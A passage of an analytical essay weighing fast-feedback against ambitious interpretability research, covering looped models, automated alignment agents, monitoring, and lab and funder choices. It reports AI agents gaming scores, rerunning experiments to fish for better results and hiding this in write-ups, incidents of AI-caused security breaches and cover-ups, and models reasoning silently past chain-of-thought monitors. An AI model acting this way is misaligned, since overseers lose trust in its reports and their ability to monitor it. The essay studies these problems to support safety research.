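Steering may depend on how the loop receives the prompt. Ouro receives the prompt once and then carries it only in its activations. Huginn starts from random activations and receives the prompt again on every pass. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise at the start of the loop, noise four times as large as the activations reduced Ouro's output to broken or unrelated text, while Huginn and similar models were largely unaffected by noise fifty times as large. If a deliberate change fades in the same way,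 researchers would have to steer models like Huginn on every pass, which steering methods for ordinary transformers did not need to account for.

### Whether it was right to wait

Events partly support the decision to wait. By OpenAI's account, Astra's architecture is a limited form of recurrence, so a team that had spent 2025 building tools for models that reason at length in vectors could have found that few of them applied. Once researchers knew what to study, they moved fast, producing an estimate of Astra's time horizon within a week of the news and studies of smaller looped models by October. Thinking Machines Lab's November release covers mechanistic interpretability as well as monitoring, and its open weights let other teams study the internals of a capable looped model.

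But the form of these models was better known than Nanda and colleagues implied. Researchers proposed looped transformers in 2018, and both Huginn and Ouro were public by the end of 2025. A small team could have found out then that the model repeats the same stages on every pass, or that a lens fails between passes. It could have learned less about monitoring, because Huginn rarely made meaningful use of the hints in its prompts and didn't reliably follow instructions to conceal them. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang left it out of their main tests for those reasons.

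Waiting also meant most of the evidence arrived after OpenAI had made its choice. In September, nobody outside the company could say how much a given amount of looping weakens monitoring, so critics and defenders argued mainly from principle. The earlier calculation of the value of waiting assumed that a researcher could still act usefully after the news. That is true for a researcher choosing a project, but less true for one who hopes to influence which architecture a company adopts.

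The most useful preparation was work that didn't depend on the form of the new models. *Think Fast* measured unwritten reasoning in ordinary transformers before Astra appeared, which gave researchers a baseline for the later jump in unwritten reasoning. Its main weakness was that it had too few long tasks, and someone could have added more without knowing anything about recurrent depth.

The simple decision model also assumes that fast work keeps all its value as long as the architecture stays the same, and this episode shows that it may not. Reading the chain of thought is one of the fastest methods available, and better pretraining would be reducing its value even if nobody had built a looped model. Suppose fast work keeps only 70% of its value under an unchanged architecture. With the first set of numbers, its value at even odds falls from 1.65 to 1.20 per unit of effort, which is still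 above the 0.85 for general work. But the chance of keeping today's architecture above which fast work is the better choice rises from 0.17 to 0.27.

These developments give some support to Gao's expectation that future models would look different, but researchers in ambitious interpretability had no replacement ready. The proposed repairs are closer to fast-feedback work. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. It needs neither labels nor a monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less readable through compression, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. Such training can encourage a model to write more of what matters, but it presumably leaves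 the model able to reason silently.

Pachocki hopes that OpenAI can make its models' chains of thought easier to monitor, and thinks there could be great value in combining chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read activations. Building activation monitors would suit researchers with interpretability skills, and it may be worth starting soon, while models still write down most of their difficult reasoning. Researchers can use that text to label the corresponding activations, then train a monitor on the labeled data. As models write less, those labels will become scarcer and less reliable.

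## Experiments in automating each kind of research

AI agents can now do some safety research on their own. If they speed up one research direction more than the other, the rates of progress in the decision model change, and people may be needed for different work. The published experiments provide much more evidence about fast-feedback work than about general interpretability, because agents are easiest to test on problems where a computer can score the answer.

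### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude trained other models to behave better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures, including deception, leaking private information and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure they picked an open-weight model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve, and three to five public benchmarks. The agents then followed a loop:

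1. Four agents survey the literature and write a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the guide and the results so far, search the web, and each choose a method to try.
3. Each agent describes its method in a short paper before it sees any results.
4. A monitor reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
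5. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip.
6. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it, and they return to step 2.

This went on for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 at the reported $4 per agent-hour, not counting the chips. The score on each benchmark was

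share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

so a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's short account of the study. The gains also held on tests the agents had not optimised for. For each of the ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations to draw out bad behaviour in another, showed an improvement too.

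Anthropic says the methods did not degrade the models' capabilities, but its check used only 200 or 300 questions for each of three abilities and could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. The ability to follow instructions fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop is statistically significant, but if the methods had no effect and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be about 1 in 1,000.

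Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, allowing up to eight hours for each. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favors the agents, though, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

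People still made an important contribution by choosing the benchmarks. When a team of agents optimised only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model processes), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Three teams working on jailbreaks also made almost no average gain outside the benchmark each had optimised. Sonnet 4's training on honeypots had similarly failed to generalise.

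The agents also used earlier interpretability research. To counter jailbreaks, they combined ordinary safety training with edits to the direction that controls refusal. The best method for reducing sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, steered the model's activations to produce better training examples. When the rules excluded steering and several other techniques, the best result fell from 26.4% of the gap to 18.7%, although each figure comes from a single run. Findings from slower research can therefore become more valuable when agents can try them in hundreds of combinations.

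Anthropic then tested a case closer to its intended future use, in which a weaker model aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agents were optimising for the Petri audit here, so it was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

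### Weak models supervising stronger ones

An earlier Anthropic experiment, from April 2026, dealt with a less settled problem. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are, and researchers imitate this by having a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured how much of the strong model's ability survives such poor teaching:

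performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

Suppose a weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on true labels is right 80% of the time. If a student trained by the weak teacher is right 75% of the time, it has recovered 0.75 of the gap between them. On the main task, judging which of two chatbot answers people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

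The best idea also worked on mathematics and programming, but another idea the team tested worked only on mathematics. When the team applied one of the top ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they implemented it poorly, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the data and models the agents worked with.

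The agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, some changed one answer at a time, resubmitted, and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. In the August study, a monitor found cheating in 2.4% of attempts. In most of these, the agent trained the same model again in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

Human direction did help in the April experiment. The agents improved much faster when each began with a different broad direction than when they all chose freely, because without directions they soon converged on a few approaches. Detailed ideas that Claude wrote in advance made them do worse. This and the August result suggest that a person's rough sense of where to look may help agents more than a finished proposal, though the two studies used different problems and different versions of Claude.

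### Agents in general interpretability

Automation in general interpretability has mostly meant describing the parts of a network. OpenAI's 2023 project had little success, with only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Manual work was hardly more encouraging. When Anthropic had a person rate neurons in a one-layer model that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Goodfire's agents have since reached 95% accuracy on Qwen3.6, but on a different kind of test, so the figures can't be compared to measure how much the agents have improved.

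Besides having agents write labels, Cammarata wants researchers to propose explanations of neurons and circuits and test them with experiments "at agentic scale". If neurons are as readable as he believes, agents could test thousands of small explanations a day, and general interpretability would get much of the quick feedback that its critics say it lacks.

But agents need something to optimise, and Cammarata warns against optimising any single score for how "clean" a network is. He thinks such a score should serve only as a rough guide, and he would rather treat each neuron and circuit according to its own role. The DeepMind team's experience with SAEs is a reason to take this warning seriously. Agents told to reduce reconstruction error in 2024 could have repeated that team's year of work in a week without getting any closer to a useful tool.

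Agents have also run interpretability experiments, with mixed success. A coding agent rebuilt the Jacobian lens on Qwen from the published paper, but Anthropic's auditing agents often got the right evidence from a white-box tool and didn't follow up on it. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as a separate research orientation and discuss guardrails for it.

Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton ran a more open-ended test, giving an AI system the research questions behind two papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, which is close to steering research, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究*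 (2026), republished from *Nature*'s Chinese channel.

The system handled the engineering well enough. It ran hundreds of experiments, surveyed the literature competently and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on hypotheses too early, did not go back when a method failed, reviewed its own work too leniently and left much of its time and computing power unused. The original authors may have preferred their own approaches, and two projects are a small sample. Still, these are serious weaknesses for research in which the agent has no score to show that it is on the wrong track. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which reports the same experiment, argues that tests with easily checked answers leave out this kind of work.

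### How good agents are at choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures experimental judgement separately from programming skill. Models designed experiments and interpreted the results on eight AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent did the implementation. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one H100 chip. The best expert attempt at each task became the standard.

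Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, so models are improving more in how fast they reach good solutions than in how good those solutions are.

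Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts produced none either, so the result is as much evidence about short optimisation tasks as about AI. One clear weakness of the models was that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that variation.

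The most relevant experiment for choosing a research direction hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the scoring method, so nobody knows whether their efficiency would have fallen as much without it. If the drop is real, it equals only about three months of progress at the current rate. But these tasks still had a definite score, whereas in much of general interpretability researchers have yet to agree on what the score should be.

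A clear metric did not guarantee success when the task required a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the human method, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 did not improve on the starting point.

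Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better number, which Fable 5 described in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups mostly hid this. Even newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did not fully match its result, so carrying out the idea was also difficult. The comparison is harsh, because the test used a human method already known to work, and many researchers given the same budget would also have failed. Still, it suggests that automation is partly limited by the step from improving known methods to inventing new ones, and both research directions need some of both kinds of work.

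### Two views of where people should work

Wen and colleagues draw two conclusions from their results, which suggest different priorities for human researchers. First, once agents take over well-specified problems, people will be free to make "vaguer, riskier bets" that need human judgement. Second, the main bottleneck is now designing evaluations, so people should look for metrics that agents can pursue without overfitting.

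The decision model shows why the difference matters. Suppose agents replace people in fast work and supply an amount *A* of it, where 1 is as much as the whole human field could do. The total value becomes F√(x + A) + G√(1 − x), and the best share of human effort for fast work is

x = (F² − AG²) / (F² + G²)

With the first set of numbers (F = 1.65 and G = 0.85), this share falls from 79% without agents to 58% when *A* is 1 and 16% when *A* is 3. Suppose instead that people must set up and check each problem, and that agents double what a person achieves in fast work. *F* then doubles, and the best share rises to 94%. Agents can therefore be a reason to leave fast work if they replace people, or to move into it if they make people more productive. Agents that helped equally with general work would weaken both effects.

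The August study fits the second view in one respect, since the agents' success depended on people choosing several good benchmarks. But Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each attempt slow. Research judgement is also hard to turn into a metric. Anthropic looked for cases where researchers agreed when it built TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, but it estimates that other researchers would agree with the labels only 77% of the time.

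Parts of general interpretability already have demanding tests, such as the Alignment Research Center's. Agents could work on the 432-parameter network that the centre's researchers could not explain, and their findings could be tested on other networks held back for that purpose. If the agents succeeded, people who want general understanding would have good reason to write more such tests. However, a high score might not be enough. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people can't easily verify, and ambitious interpretability needs explanations that people can follow.

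Repeating TasteVal's hidden-metric experiment with human experts would test the first view. If the experts lost much less than the models, people would have an advantage in work without metrics. If both lost half, the models' overall lead would carry over to that work, and switching to it would protect people from competition only briefly.

It would also help to know whether fixes found by optimising today's benchmarks prevent failures that people discover later. A developer could keep the models that agents have trained and test them a year later on problems nobody had listed when the models were trained. A funder could also randomly assign similar research teams either to build metrics for agents or to work on the same problem directly, then have outside researchers judge what each team had learned. If they judged that the metric-building teams had learned little, that would favour leaving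 the vague problems to people, even if the agents had scored very well.

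## What research groups have chosen

Research groups know things that outsiders don't, such as how their unpublished projects went and how their unreleased models behave, so their choices are some evidence about which direction works better. But each group has its own reasons to prefer certain work, such as a model to release or a paper to publish, and anyone who draws conclusions from its choices has to allow for those reasons.

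### Anthropic's target for 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a deadline for the general programme in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The longer-term hope was an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would probably reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, its vulnerability to jailbreaks, and much else. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix what they found, and scan it again.

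Amodei said he would bet strongly that such a scan would exist within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Yet he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, in which case the scan would come at least three years too late. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but that is shorter than the delay. He also argued that every advance helps people diagnose some problems, so interpretability can be useful before it is complete. On this point he was closer to Nanda than the comparison with an MRI suggests.

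Much work also remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3%. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected there to be millions.

Anthropic still looks far from its target for 2027, which is weeks away. Its internal evidence about the Mythos 5 incidents was only "weakly suggestive". Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the company's latest plans, reports that Anthropic considers white-box monitoring too unreliable to be its main defence, but useful for catching what black-box monitoring misses.

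### The problems Google DeepMind picked

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction during 2025 and announced the change that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In his talk the next day, Nanda said the team was influenced by its disappointing year with SAEs and by Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5. He pointed out that nobody could have done the audit a year earlier, because models weren't capable enough to show the behaviour. So the team changed direction partly because current models had become more worth studying.

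A companion post from Google DeepMind lists problems the team wants people to work on, including finding out why a model did something harmful. If a model puts a security hole into important monitoring code, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused, because the two call for different responses. The team thinks interpretability is good at providing qualitative insights but weak at providing complete or precise ones. It therefore wants researchers to gather evidence about individual incidents rather than try to prove that a model is aligned.

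The team is also interested in monitoring. Probes reuse computation the model already does, so a company could run them on everything and investigate only what they flag. The team wants more work on comparing a model before and after training, building agents that do interpretability research, and using a model's internals to influence what it learns. It acknowledges that the last idea would require companies to change their training systems considerably, and that simply collecting better data is a very strong baseline.

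The post is most critical of the field's neglect of reasoning models. Most interpretability methods examine how a model computes a single token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers and picks each one partly at random. One method the team supervised treats each sentence of the reasoning as a step and estimates how much it mattered:

importance of a sentence = P(right answer | reasoning up to and including it) − P(right answer | reasoning before it)

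Researchers estimate each probability by letting the model continue from that point 100 times and counting the right answers. If 40 of 100 continuations are right before the sentence and 75 of 100 after it, the sentence raised the chance of success by about 35 percentage points. With samples of this size, a difference of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. Scoring every sentence in a 200-sentence chain of thought takes about 20,000 continuations, which is practical for a small open-weight model but takes much more compute for a large one.

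The team had language models search the transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning for odd behaviour and found unusual displays of emotion and cases where the model recognised that it was being tested. Training may have reinforced any behaviour that appears in these transcripts, so they are a good place to look for the origins of a flaw, but researchers outside the company can't read them.

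### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team historically put most of its effort into the long-term programme of decomposing networks into readable components and working out how these interact. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to affect AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has also started research that describes model cognition at several levels of abstraction, so a useful description no longer has to start from the smallest parts.

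Lindsey's reasons are largely about what safety work needs now. The company needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour after it happens, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will shape later models.

Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less effective way to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that white-box monitoring is more urgent, and that the team has to evaluate and deploy it as well as improve it.

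The need to explain misbehaviour comes from real incidents, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The team has put a lot of effort into investigating these incidents and explaining them to the public. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of the situation drove its decision. Lindsey considers both natural questions for interpretability, but in the published incident reports, black-box experiments answered most of these questions.

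Researchers need to predict the effects of training because alignment training, in Lindsey's words, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* had found the same problem with training on honeypots.

The team now names two applied directions: monitoring misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes. According to Sina, the root-cause work combines changing the context, resampling the model's responses, analysing its activations and locating the parts of the network responsible for the behaviour. AI research agents have made some early progress on that last step. Researchers who can locate those parts may be able to identify which training produced the behaviour, and perhaps remove the behaviour.

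Anthropic is also continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise. Sina connects this to the company's work on the global workspace, which produced the Jacobian lens, and to earlier studies of how models represent emotions, personality and their own internal states. Such research can take years, but it concerns whole patterns of thought and doesn't require a full list of a network's components.

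Anthropic's directions overlap a good deal with the list Google DeepMind published a year earlier, but the two teams give different reasons for changing direction. DeepMind emphasised slow progress towards complete reverse engineering, which is evidence about the rate of progress *r* in the decision model. Lindsey emphasised urgent problems, which would be a reason to change direction even if the old programme had been going well. Sina adds in a commentary that researchers gradually came to see complete reverse engineering as extremely difficult and perhaps impossible in the near term, but doesn't attribute this view to Lindsey.

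The horizon, June 2027 to June 2028, is also much shorter than DeepMind's ten years. That makes sense if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, but looks hasty if AGI comes in 2050. Even so, the new work still has to transfer to later models. Anthropic releases models every few months, so a monitor that takes 18 months to build has to work on models several versions newer than the one it was started on.

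### OpenAI, Goodfire and the Alignment Research Center

OpenAI has supported general interpretability work through Gao's team, which trains sparse models that people can read. It has also looked outside the company for help with more urgent problems. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders met several times with the startup, Goodfire, in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to work out how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The leaders considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

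This was an urgent need, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's general research on neurons, so a company in a hurry may still want general methods. The price is weak evidence that the methods work, since it would also reflect hopes for the business and the value of keeping the staff away from competitors. Goodfire had raised $150 million that February, according to PYMNTS's *Interpretability news and trends* (2026).

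On 16 November, OpenAI announced a smaller arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four outside groups, Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, will examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will work at OpenAI's offices for six weeks and study how well the company's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

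Altman had promised outside researchers "employee-level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. Six weeks is long enough to test whether an evaluation misses something but far too short to develop a general method, so this kind of access mainly helps researchers who already have their tools.

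The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has continued to work on theory, and it studies networks so small that access to commercial models hardly matters. Its persistence suggests that informed people still consider a long research programme worthwhile, but this is limited evidence because most people who join a centre devoted to one programme already believed in it.

### How many people work on each direction

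The best public estimate of staffing comes from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series of surveys of the field. It estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability.

That group is small enough for a single team to change its size noticeably. If a laboratory moved 20 people into pragmatic work, the total would rise by between a third and two thirds. In the square-root model, the next person to join would then add 13–23% less than before. The estimate predates Lindsey's update, so the group is probably larger now, and Nanda and colleagues' advice to the next researcher may already be somewhat less true.

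The reviewers say they spent only about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of the subjects. Someone from one group commented that its entry listed invented titles for its work and a critique that didn't exist, probably written by a language model. The categories are also loose. Amodei is listed under pragmatic interpretability, although his essay is one of the best-known statements of the more ambitious goal.

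Fast-feedback work can also be found in evaluation, the testing of what models can do and tend to do. The review lists 34 papers on testing capabilities, 13 on how well models act autonomously, 11 on their awareness of themselves and their situation, 6 on weapons of mass destruction and 5 on measuring progress towards AGI. These counts show that a lot of fast-feedback work happens outside interpretability, though they can't be converted into staff numbers, because one paper may take a week and another two years.

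### How much to infer from these choices

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved towards fast-feedback work. This is weaker evidence that others should do the same if the teams would have moved regardless of which direction was better.

Suppose a laboratory is three times as likely to make this move if fast-feedback work is the better choice as if it is not. Someone who starts at even odds should then be 75% confident in fast-feedback work after one such move and 90% confident after two independent ones. If the second laboratory simply followed the first, confidence should stay at 75%. If both would have moved anyway because their products needed it, the moves are not evidence and confidence should stay at 50%.

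The groups are not independent. Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 influenced DeepMind, and DeepMind praises Lindsey's work on whether models can report on their own internal states in its list of research areas. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* names Anthropic among the investors and describes a team drawn from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Goodfire is assessing OpenAI, which considered buying Goodfire and competes with its shareholder Anthropic. OpenAI's terms for the assessments do cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

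Companies also need answers before a release and after an incident. A slow programme can't provide them on time, even if it would do more good in the end. But interpretability has a commercial motive too. According to Amodei's essay, Anthropic hoped to sell it to industries that highly value explanations. Academics have a different bias, because a new kind of autoencoder is easier to publish than the discovery that a clearer prompt fixes the problem. Universities may therefore build too many new methods, even where simple ones work.

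A choice is more informative when it goes against a group's incentives. DeepMind's team gave up a programme it had built its reputation on and published results that made its own earlier work look less useful. That choice deserves more weight than a company's decision to investigate its own incidents. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's support for sparse models that it can't sell or scale to its largest systems counts somewhat in favour of general work. The choices are weaker evidence of how the two directions compare over ten years, because no group has tried both for that long.

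### Choosing from different positions

Nanda says his team chooses research by starting with everything that might help AGI go well. It then keeps only what is necessary for that, then what interpretability researchers are unusually well placed to do, and finally what they can test on today's models. Other groups can follow the same steps and reach different answers because their strengths differ.

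A team at an AI lab should give priority to work that nobody else can do. It can read training transcripts, compare versions of a model from different stages of training, and try methods that change how a model trains. It can also test a model before release, as Anthropic did when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders in the audit of Opus 4.6. Most of this is fast-feedback work. New releases and incidents can keep taking up the team's time, so a team that wants to keep doing some basic science has to reserve people for it in advance.

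**A university group** has less access but can stay with one question for longer. Amodei thought interpretability suited academics because it resembles basic science and much of it doesn't need huge amounts of computing power. The amount varies by project, since ARC's small networks take little computing power to study, while sparse models like OpenAI's take a lot to train. A university can also compare the companies' tools fairly because it has no stake in which one wins. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code along with trained autoencoders for popular open models, so outsiders can test the method without repeating the step that takes the most computing power.

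A student has to learn a craft and show results within a few years, so a project that produces nothing until the end is riskier for them. A small improvement to a general method can be a good compromise. As a fellow in the Anthropic Fellows Program, Ayonrinde worked with Lindsey on an improved version of the Jacobian lens. In the original lens, some text positions contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde grouped similar activations, fitted a separate matrix to each group, and learned how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly meant discarding the bad groups. The new lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, and anyone can try it on an open Qwen model. This was general work with quick tests, and it would have taught a student useful skills even if it had failed. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032, after some forecasts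 expect AGI and long before others do. That is another reason to prefer a series of projects that are each useful on their own.

**A funder** should look at what companies already pay for. In the first example of the decision model, the best split for the whole field was 79% fast work and 21% general work. If companies provide much of the effort and spend it all on fast work, the people funded by everyone else should do more general work to compensate:

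| Companies' share of all effort | Best share of the remaining effort for general work | The same, if general work has a 40% chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 4% |
| 50% | 42% | 8% |
| 70% | 70% | 14% |
| 90% | 100% | 41% |

So when a laboratory moves towards fast work, a funder may have reason to move the other way. The funder should follow the laboratory only if they think the move is new evidence about how well each direction works. A funder persuaded by DeepMind's account of slow progress should lower *G*, which would reduce all the shares in the table. A funder who thinks Anthropic moved mainly to deal with urgent incidents should keep *G* unchanged and fund more of the work the company stopped doing.

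The length of a grant matters too. Suppose a general project produces nothing until its fifth year, and a funder offers three years with a 60% chance of two more. The project then has at most a 60% chance of producing anything, and the funder pays for 4.2 years on average. A guaranteed five-year grant costs 19% more on average but raises the expected result by 67%. These figures assume that renewal decisions are no better than chance. If reviewers can recognise a failing project after three years, the shorter grant saves money, and the funder could get some of the benefits of both grants by agreeing at the start on a test for renewal.
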